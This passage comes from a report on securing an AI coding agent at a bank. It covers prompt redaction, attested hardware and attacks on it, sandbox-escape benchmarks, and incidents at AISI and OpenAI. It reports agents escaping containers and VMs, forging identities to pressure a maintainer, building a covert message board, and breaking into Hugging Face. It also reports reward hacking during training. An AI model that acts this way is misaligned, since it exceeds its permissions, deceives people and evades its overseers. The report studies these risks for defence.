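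A contract gives the bank a right to sue and perhaps to audit, and a provider with thousands of business customers has a lot to lose from breaking it. But the bank can't see whether a prompt has been deleted, and no contract overrides the legal orders described earlier.

### Removing sensitive values before they leave

A redaction gateway is a program on the bank's side that finds sensitive values in each request and replaces them with placeholders. The account number in the failing test's error message might become "ACCOUNT_1". When the reply arrives, the gateway puts the real number back. The provider never receives the number, so the bank has to trust the gateway's detector rather than trust the provider to delete data.

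Redacting personal data before calling a hosted model adds little delay. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested four detectors on 100 invented résumés. One used the résumé owner's name, which it was given, and regular expressions, which are patterns that match values with a set form, such as phone numbers. It caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every referee's name, because names have no fixed form and it had been given only the owner's. The other three added a small language-processing model and caught all the personal data. The fastest of these took about 13 milliseconds, compared with more than nine seconds for a typical call to a large model.

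The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on real documents. The résumés averaged 523 characters, followed one layout and used only five referees' names. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions after the detector labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

Material from coding agents is harder to filter. Agyemang and colleagues built a gateway for these agents and tested it on 1,300 invented prompts. With Microsoft's widely used Presidio detector and a set of patterns, the gateway still let through, word for word, 7.0% of personal details, 16.2% of secrets such as passwords and keys, and 42.8% of the sensitive items in proprietary code. If each miss were independent, a configuration file with ten secrets would leak at least one about 83% of the time (1 − 0.838¹⁰). The agent also resends its history with each request, so a value that the gateway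 keeps missing goes out with every later request.

The gateway did better when a small local model first answered the easy requests itself and rewrote the others to remove identifying details. No personal details went out word for word, and the rate for code fell to 12.3%. Much of this improvement came from sending fewer requests to the hosted model. The local model answered 94% of the prompts about personal data but only 38% of those about code, so a coding team would benefit least. Rewriting can also remove details that the hosted model needs. If fewer than 70% of a prompt's key technical terms survive, the gateway discards the rewrite and sends the version with placeholders.

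Redaction is difficult partly because people disagree about what is sensitive. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked up 200 varied documents, and 85 other people then redacted some of them. The two groups agreed on 89.4% of the items that nobody should share, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. The researchers also scored 35 models from 0 to 1, giving credit for redacting the required items and deducting for redacting too much. The best small models, which an organisation could run on its own machines, scored 0.58. The strongest large models averaged 0.71, but many of those are hosted, so a bank using one for redaction would first have to send the host its unredacted documents.

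For the overdraft-fee bug, a gateway could reliably hide the account number if the bank's account numbers have a fixed format, but not the fee module, because the model has to read that code to repair it. *PlanTwin* adds that the structure of the remaining text can also reveal information. Redaction therefore suits a bank that wants to protect customers' details and is willing to show its source code to the provider.

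### Keeping the operator out

The trusted execution environment that hides Google's parameters from a customer can also hide a customer's prompts from a provider. In this form, it is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's own software never holds. The bank can use remote attestation to check the machine before it sends anything. If a provider offered the bank's coding agent such a service, a request would go through five steps:

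1. **Measurement.** When the provider starts the virtual machine, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to that software changes the fingerprint.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor signs its own report that it is running in confidential mode, and *C8s* (2026) combines the two reports so that one check covers both. The report can also carry a public encryption key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine.
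3. **Key release.** The bank's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with those it has approved. Inside the server, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the graphics processor releases its session keys only once the attestation checks out.
4. **Decryption.** The bank encrypts the prompt so that only the virtual machine can open it. The machine decrypts it and passes it to the graphics processor over an encrypted link, where the model works on it.
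5. **Reply.** The machine encrypts the answer before it leaves the protected area, and the bank decrypts it.

The fingerprint lets the bank check which software received its prompt, whereas with a contract it would have to take the provider's word. But the fingerprint is only useful if somebody has examined the software it identifies. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect and lists each version in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. The servers, which use Apple's own chips, are designed to keep no user data after replying and to give Apple's staff no way to log in and view it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address.

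Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips inside a similar protected environment. The user's device uses attestation to verify the servers before sending them encrypted data. Apple and Google built these systems mainly for features on personal devices, such as summaries and suggestions, not for a company's coding agents.

NVIDIA's confidential mode is more relevant to the bank because any hosting company can buy the hardware. The mode was introduced with the H100 graphics processor and works together with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

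### What the protection costs

Running a model this way slows it only slightly if the operator sets it up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on the H100, and the loss shrank as the server handled larger inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

Asad and Grunseid compared runs on one NVIDIA B200 server with the protection on and off, changing nothing else. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their performance, but standard software with its usual settings lost 30–40%. The loss comes mainly from sending each instruction to the graphics processor through an encrypted channel, which raised the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulation of a model producing text, each step needed about 181 instructions, and the protection made a step 2.4 times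 slower. Recording the whole sequence once and submitting it as a single unit cut the slowdown to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, but their method is careful and they report unfavorable results too. They didn't measure how long attestation takes. Operators may also need spare capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

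These costs are too small to explain why a bank can't buy attested processing from a leading developer. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's API data terms listed an option for customers to verify by attestation where their prompts go. A bank that wanted this would probably have to use an open-weight model from a specialised host, and would lose access to the best models, which were the main reason to stay with a hosted service.

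### Attacks on the hardware

The scheme depends on two secret keys in the processor, one that encrypts memory and one that signs attestation reports. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory and its circuit board. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail worked on DDR5, and therefore on Intel's and AMD's latest protected machines.

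*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and learn from the repetitions. Fixing this would require changing the processor's hardware.

According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail attack required physical access to the server and full administrative control of it. With that access, attackers could extract the key used to attest Intel machines and produce valid attestation reports without a protected machine. SecurityWeek adds that the attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, because their attestation depends on the protected virtual machine beside them.

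*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheap device that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption hides the data but doesn't prove that it is current. The researchers could use this to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. The attacker again needs both the device and control of the server, but can install the device in minutes (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

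The manufacturers responded to the 2025 attacks by saying their products were never meant to resist physical tampering. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope.

That answer is reasonable if the likely attacker is an outsider, because a large provider guards its data centres well. It is less helpful to a bank that wants protection from the provider itself, since the provider controls the security staff. Physical security at one site also offers less protection when reports can be forged, because an attacker who extracts a signing key from a server in a poorly protected building can use it to sign a report for a false server anywhere. *TEE Anchor* therefore proposes that organisations endorse particular machines, so that customers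 would have a reason to reject a valid-looking report from any other machine.

Researchers at TU Dresden found a related problem that doesn't require a forged attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so that the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. This is possible because attestation shows which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

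Other attacks need no device, so the manufacturers can't dismiss them as physical tampering:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD server processors.
- *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor could read and change the memory of AMD's protected machines, or forge their reports.
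- *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data from such machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD registered this as a vulnerability.
- TDXRay, on Intel machines, allows a malicious host to infer secrets from patterns of memory use. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that developers can prevent this by writing the software inside the machine so that those patterns don't depend on secret data.

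All four attacks start from a compromised host. A cloud operator already controls its host, so these attacks matter more to the bank than those that need a device. Still, an administrator can read prompts on an ordinary server with standard tools, while reading them on a protected server takes a research-grade attack that may stop working after an update. The hardware therefore protects the bank's data better than a contract does, but it doesn't prove that the operator can't read the data.

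### What attestation cannot show

Even if the hardware were flawless, the bank would still have to judge the software. A program's fingerprint can match the one the bank approved even if the program logs every prompt. If the provider updates its software each week, somebody has to examine each new version before the bank approves its fingerprint.

Attestation also doesn't limit what the bank sends. *PlanTwin* objects that protected hardware in general guards data during processing but doesn't determine how much of that data the model needed to see. Agyemang and colleagues found that a protected server on its own received every sensitive item in readable form, because it has to read the prompt to answer it.

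Attested hardware does not protect the agent's other connections. Suppose the phished employee's agent had used a model on such hardware. The bank's software would have checked the fingerprint, encrypted the prompt and received a reply that nobody else could read. That reply would still have contained the command to send the cloud credentials to the attacker's server, and the agent's loop would have run it on the employee's computer without invalidating the attestation report.

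## Whether isolation holds against the most capable agents

Wherever the bank's model runs, its sandbox has to limit what a harmful command can reach. The sandbox can serve as the main defence only if the code inside can't break out. In 2026, several researchers told AI agents to try to escape. The agents escaped from containers with known weaknesses, and one escaped from an ordinary virtual machine that its owner had updated. There is less evidence about smaller, better-hardened virtual machines, and about how often agents would try to escape without being asked.

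### Escaping from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 escape tasks. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

An escape test could endanger the tester's computer, so the team put one sandbox inside another. Each container runs in a virtual machine, and a file on that machine, outside the container, holds a short secret text called a flag. The model can run commands only in the container. If it submits the exact text of the flag, it has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

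The prompt told the model to get out of the container but didn't name the weakness. In most tasks, the model had administrator rights inside the container. It had an internet connection but no search tool, and nobody was watching for signs of an attack.

Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime, which sets up each container and its permissions, and six involve the kernel. Security researchers already knew about every weakness. The team added each one and checked that a prepared script could exploit it. One expert rated the tasks' difficulty, and two others independently gave similar ratings.

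| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Estimated time for an expert | Escapes by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | A careless setting, such as access to Docker's control socket | Up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 attempts |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive permissions, or a known flaw that takes several steps to exploit | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | A complex flaw in the kernel or the container software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 attempts |

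The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages that Marchand and colleagues report. They first tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, and gave each model five attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an overall success rate of 50%, about the same as Opus 4.5. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of attempts and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 16%.

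Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of this budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a model may make no visible progress on a particular one until it has used many tokens. A container that withstands attacks in a test with a small token budget may therefore fail when the budget is larger. Many attempts cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford hundreds.

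The team also told two models which weakness to look for. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved only when its token budget was small. Finding the flaw was therefore a large part of the difficulty for Opus, and an attacker can skip that step if a public security notice describes the flaw.

While the team was building the benchmark, models found four unplanned ways out. Two used default login details that the virtual machine's software had left in place, and two used a different known flaw in the same outdated kernel. The researchers closed these gaps by changing the login settings and removing kernel features and permissions that the tasks didn't need. A bank's engineers could probably overlook similar gaps, since specialists in sandboxing missed these.

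Within two months of publication, a newer model had largely solved the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task, including the five in which no earlier model had escaped. It failed in only 14 attempts, each time by crashing its own sandbox, typically about a tenth of the way through. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash on a real system would end the agent's work and attract attention. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so a better model may account for only part of the improvement.

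These results show that a capable model reliably finds careless settings, which are common in developers' tools. They don't measure how well a patched and carefully configured container holds, because every container in the benchmark had a weakness. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first round used an already disclosed flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum for strong separation, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions.

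### Escaping from an ordinary virtual machine

A hypervisor may not be enough either. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an experiment at the security firm Trail of Bits. Dinaburg told an agent using GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a virtual machine on his development computer and read a flag file on the host. The virtual machine used QEMU, which emulates a computer's hardware, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

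After about an hour, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel contained a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and had written its own exploit because no public one existed. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes, but the agent completed only two, because this exploit crashed the host without giving the agent access to it.

Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel available for Debian 12, his version of Linux. This time the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The agent combined a published flaw that Debian hadn't yet fixed with a bug that libslirp's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem.

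For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from their newest source code, without the features he didn't need. The agent looked for new flaws and eventually combined four. Three were zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. The fourth was a kernel flaw that Linux's developers had fixed, but the fix had not reached Debian. According to CyberInsider, the flaws involved how QEMU emulates a hardware component, how KVM manages memory, and how libslirp handles network packets.

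The agent worked for about 12 hours with little human help. Dinaburg says his main job was restarting the computer whenever the kernel froze. The agent read source code and research papers, wrote its own tests, abandoned approaches that failed, and passed parts of the work to other agents.

The host was an easier target than a bank's server should be. It ran Debian 12, which was no longer the current release, and Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's protections against certain processor flaws. The virtual machine could also reach a print server with a known vulnerability. Because he expected crashes, he started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there. This gave the agent a chance to cheat, though he could check the final exploit for cheating.

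The agent tried to exploit the processor flaws, but the method was too unreliable, and a Linux security feature stopped its attack on the print server. The old kernel mattered more, because the final exploit used a flaw that a newer kernel would not have had. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have found another flaw to use instead.

Dinaburg's title is broader than his result. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes his conclusion about off-the-shelf virtual machines, which is that they offer too much to attack and that even a display adds risk. Many developers use these machines, so the result matters even if better designs can contain an agent.

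### Whether smaller virtual machines hold

Anthropic's good experience with hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp seems to contradict Dinaburg's result. Anthropic trusts gVisor and seccomp because they have withstood well-resourced attackers for years. But QEMU and KVM are also long established, and GPT-5.6-Cyber still found new flaws in them within hours.

The two accounts can both be true. Anthropic's products use other hypervisors, and most of their users want help with ordinary work, so few agents spend 12 hours attacking the sandbox. Anthropic's record shows that these tools hold up in everyday use, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would withstand a capable agent's sustained attempt to escape.

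A smaller virtual machine monitor, the program that manages a virtual machine from the host, should give a highly capable agent less code to attack. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* explains that the monitor QEMU emulates disks, network cards and other devices, and that each emulated device has to interpret data from untrusted code. Firecracker, a smaller monitor, leaves out most of these devices. But its microVMs still rely on KVM in the host's kernel, so a flaw there can affect every microVM on the machine. Edera sells a product that avoids KVM, and says that Trail of Bits audited it and found no high-priority problems.

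Dinaburg's agent also attacked Firecracker. Edera reports that the agent couldn't escape but froze the whole host by exploiting kernel flaws. The failed escape supports the case for smaller monitors, since the same model had escaped from QEMU. But if a bank ran hundreds of sandboxes on one host, an agent that couldn't escape could still stop all of them by freezing the host.

Vercel commissioned a harder test of a microVM. Its sandboxes run code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary and assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside it. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that in an earlier test, Vercel's chief technology officer used an open-weight model to attack the sandbox. The model studied the microVM's kernel and wrote a program to search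 for crashes, but it didn't escape.

In August 2026, Vercel offered outside researchers a total of $1 million for breaking its sandbox. It would pay only for a demonstrated break, not for a flaw spotted in the code. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes how a team at the security company pwn.ai found a critical flaw within three days. The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code, which processes packets from the virtual machine, and the hypervisor was sound. Yibelo says the team found no mistakes in Vercel's configuration.

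At first the flaw revealed only 32 bytes of the host's memory at a time. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes but ran code on a host only in laboratory tests. Reading alone is serious because a host's memory may contain passwords and other customers' data. Linux's developers have since fixed the flaw, and Vercel warned other affected providers.

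In November 2026, the same team used this flaw to run code with full administrator rights on a Firecracker host, as Yibelo reports in *Firecracker VM Escape*. Vercel's final tally listed only one critical finding, so a hardened microVM had protected the company against every other entrant, but a single mistake in the host's kernel was enough to bypass it.

The pwn.ai test was a serious effort, but it isn't directly comparable with Dinaburg's experiment because people chose the questions and directed the work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the source code analysis. No agent in these tests escaped from a hardened microVM on its own. No test included a similarly persistent attack on gVisor, so Anthropic's good experience with it remains the main evidence from actual use. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

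The three completed escapes from virtual machines, two on Dinaburg's computer and one by pwn.ai, all relied at least partly on flaws in software that handles the virtual machine's network traffic. Giving a sandbox no network connection therefore removes a possible way to attack the host as well as a way to send data out. It doesn't remove flaws in KVM's memory management or in other parts of the kernel.

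### Whether defenders can fix flaws fast enough

The models that find these flaws can also help fix them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, an automated system confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. Such flaws let a program with ordinary rights take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

This result supports both sides of the dispute about how strong a sandbox has to be. Some of those 948 flaws might have let code escape from containers and process sandboxes, which rely on the host's kernel. But a kernel without them is safer for everyone, and no comparable effort was practical when each flaw took an expert weeks to find.

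But patches help only once they are installed. Both completed escapes on Dinaburg's computer used published fixes that his machine didn't have yet. An agent can read a published fix, work out what was wrong and attack computers that haven't installed it. CyberInsider reports that Trail of Bits therefore recommends installing such fixes quickly, even when they aren't labelled as security fixes. The bank may have to test and install new kernels far more often than it does now. This would be especially hard for air-gapped sites.

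Trail of Bits also recommends fresh sandboxes, short sessions and active monitoring. If the bank deleted each sandbox after half an hour, an agent would have little time to discover a new flaw. But an attacker could prepare an exploit elsewhere and deliver it through a prompt injection, and the escape might then take seconds. Crashes are a more useful warning, since they occurred in the later benchmark runs, on Dinaburg's computer and in the Firecracker test. A host that freezes while running an agent is therefore worth investigating as well as restarting.

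### Ability and inclination

All these experiments measured whether an agent can escape when told to. The bank's agent is told to repair an overdraft-fee calculation, so the bank's risk depends on how often agents try to escape as well as how often they succeed.

If agents carry out *N* tasks a year, try to escape in a fraction *t* of them, and succeed in a fraction *s* of those attempts, the expected number of escapes is *N* × *t* × *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's agents carry out 200,000 tasks a year, try to escape in one of every 50,000, and succeed in half of those attempts. The bank should then expect two escapes a year. Better isolation lowers *s*, while better training and protection against prompt injection lower *t*.

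Tests of a model's ability to escape can also reflect its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 escaped from 27% of the benchmark's containers, while the older GPT-5 escaped from 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills. But it also stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and in nearly half of its attempts it wrote something that resembled a refusal. Some of the difference may therefore come from reluctance, and the model might prove more capable than its score suggests if someone overcame that reluctance.

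The best-documented case of agents exceeding their instructions comes from AISI. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, stopped all the runs within an hour, and found no evidence of real harm.

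Those 10 runs don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI also isn't certain whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

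No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little reason to try, since they could pursue their goal through the open internet connection AISI had given them. An agent that needed something outside a closed sandbox might behave differently.

Agents have escaped isolation before, including Claude models in cases Anthropic has reported. Marchand and colleagues recall that in 2024, OpenAI's o1 used a misconfigured Docker connection during a security challenge to read protected files on the testing host. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. More generally, The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving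 in the lab* reports that every leading model AISI tested for cheating cheated.

Most of these cases come from tests, many of them tests of hacking, so they don't show how often a coding agent at a bank would try to escape. They do show that an agent may bypass a restriction to finish its task, even when it isn't trying to harm its operator. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to tell the bank's agent to break out, and the agent's own inclination would then matter only if it recognised the attack. The bank should therefore choose its isolation on the assumption that some agent will eventually try to escape.

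### Results that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would give one strong model the same time and budget to attack a process sandbox, a container, gVisor, a Firecracker microVM and an ordinary virtual machine, each on a fully updated host with no deliberate flaws. Testers would repeat each attack many times and record how much the model spent before its first escape. The case for light sandboxes would be strong if all five cost about the same to escape. If escaping a microVM cost a hundred times as much as escaping a container, the microVM's extra complexity would be easy to justify.

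Testers should then fix every flaw the model found and repeat the experiment with that model and with newer ones. If escaping became much harder after each round, defenders could expect to stay ahead by testing their own sandboxes first. If it stayed easy, no organisation could rely on isolation as its main defence, and it would have to keep anything valuable off the host. The experiment should also include ordinary monitoring, since an attack that crashes the host ten times before it succeeds is much less dangerous if someone responds to the first crash.

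Testing whether agents are inclined to escape requires a different setup, in which they do ordinary work under normal safeguards and the sandbox blocks something they need. It also requires many runs. If agents try to escape in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Even if AISI's 122 runs had been independent and typical of ordinary work, the absence of escape attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. To show with the same confidence that agents try to escape in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt.

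## Whether data leaks through permitted connections

In AISI's security challenge, the agents did their damage over an internet connection that AISI had left open, without breaking out of their virtual machines. If most leaks happen this way, a bank that pays for a stronger virtual machine will still be exposed to most of them.

The fullest evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which agents in a closed research environment reached the internet and broke into the model host Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had deliberately given them. Early accounts instead described a sandbox escape, and OpenAI's technical report does describe some breached barriers.

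### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and set the container's network rules separately. It allowed limited web browsing through a cache it controlled for some tasks and intended no internet access for others. Agents that write software still need libraries, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from a server inside its own network. The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public sites and keeps copies, so no container had to contact the outside world itself. A bank worried about agents leaking data through their choice of downloads might well build the same system.

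The server had two weaknesses. OpenAI had given many agents the same password for it, which let them store files as well as fetch them. The server could also connect to the internet, because it had to download packages.

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but left a file of its own on the server in the process. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database and reasoned that an agent in another container might have it. It left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board, which the agents built using the shared password, without exploiting a security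 flaw.

The agents needed a flaw to reach the internet, and by 26 May they had found one that made Artifactory send requests to outside addresses for them. They had learned part of what they needed from each other's notes. That same day, agents in an unrelated experiment misused the other permitted route, OpenAI's web cache, which also passed on requests that changed things on websites. These agents found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and used them to set up a relay on that site.

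### Warnings that OpenAI missed

A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. The cryptographer Matthew Green complains that the team did nothing about it (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can write working exploits, used another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

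On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it without the shared password or the vulnerable functions. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. OpenAI says the incident response leaders still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating.

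The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it again. Later that day they restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had fixed specific flaws but kept a server that many agents could write to and that could reach the internet.

JFrog fixed the flaws for all its customers. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight that JFrog credits to OpenAI's staff in its release notes. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog makes the product that failed, and the events of early July are poor evidence for this view, because the agents had moved on to a new flaw before anyone knew that the repair had failed.

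### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent working on ExploitGym escaped its container and gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around it. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. The second agent then tried to reach the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It reached the internet only by going back to Artifactory. Other agents had used that route a day earlier, and OpenAI records no container escape before then.

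Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for the others. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to make the Hugging Face servers that processed them reveal secrets and, later, run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of running code in a single server process, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. By 13 July, they had run code in 41 production processes and copied four private code repositories.

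The agents also used permitted connections at Hugging Face. They rarely needed to connect directly to the servers they had taken over, because those servers could already read and write public datasets on the site. The agents left commands in one of these datasets, and the servers collected them every five seconds and wrote the results to the same dataset.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It connected the two events only on 20 July, after an alert about something else. On 19 July, agents that controlled Artifactory had used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape the server's container and take over the host machine. From there they read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud accounts. Green points out that the kernel flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI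 hadn't patched it when it rebuilt the server.

This last escape did breach the sandbox itself, and it put OpenAI's own systems at risk. But it came six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it did not contribute to that break-in. Hugging Face's account, which Willison quotes, also describes the package server as one of the agents' permitted ways out.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

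In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators suspect that some can't be solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some reason far longer than its products allow. JFrog puts the computing used in the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours.

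Training had encouraged the habit. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during a training run used to produce the model that did most of the damage. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about equally common, but more of them contained data that the agents weren't meant to share.

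The bank's agent could also face an impossible task. If the overdraft-fee test depends on a database that the sandbox blocks, no change to the fee module will make the test pass. A persistent agent might then start examining whatever it can still reach.

A customer's agent would probably be less inclined to attack infrastructure than OpenAI's research agents were, because OpenAI ran those without the filters, instructions and reviewing model that its customers' agents have. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and agent loop from Codex, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level in preliminary experiments. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. However, OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research agents, and it doesn't say how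 the production set-up performs when a prompt injection tells the agent to look for a way out. A drop this large would still make attempts rarer, but it wouldn't close any of the routes they might use.

### How OpenAI changed the design

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI made every workload in that research environment run in a microVM, cut off all outgoing traffic, and then removed Artifactory from the environment. It shut down the research model that had led the attack and later stopped training it.

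The permanent design assumes that an agent will take over some machine or service. High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through any other system, apart from a controlled cache that some tasks need. OpenAI blocks traffic independently at the sandbox and at the edge of the cluster, and it prevents services inside from changing those rules. Any service that agents can still contact must be isolated as strictly as the agents. If Artifactory had been able to contact only a fixed list of package sites, a flaw that made it send requests anywhere would have been much less useful.

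OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of models' hidden reasoning to training runs and tests. It calculates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and the team didn't act on an alert on 27 June. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

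### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Four of the six targeted the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026).

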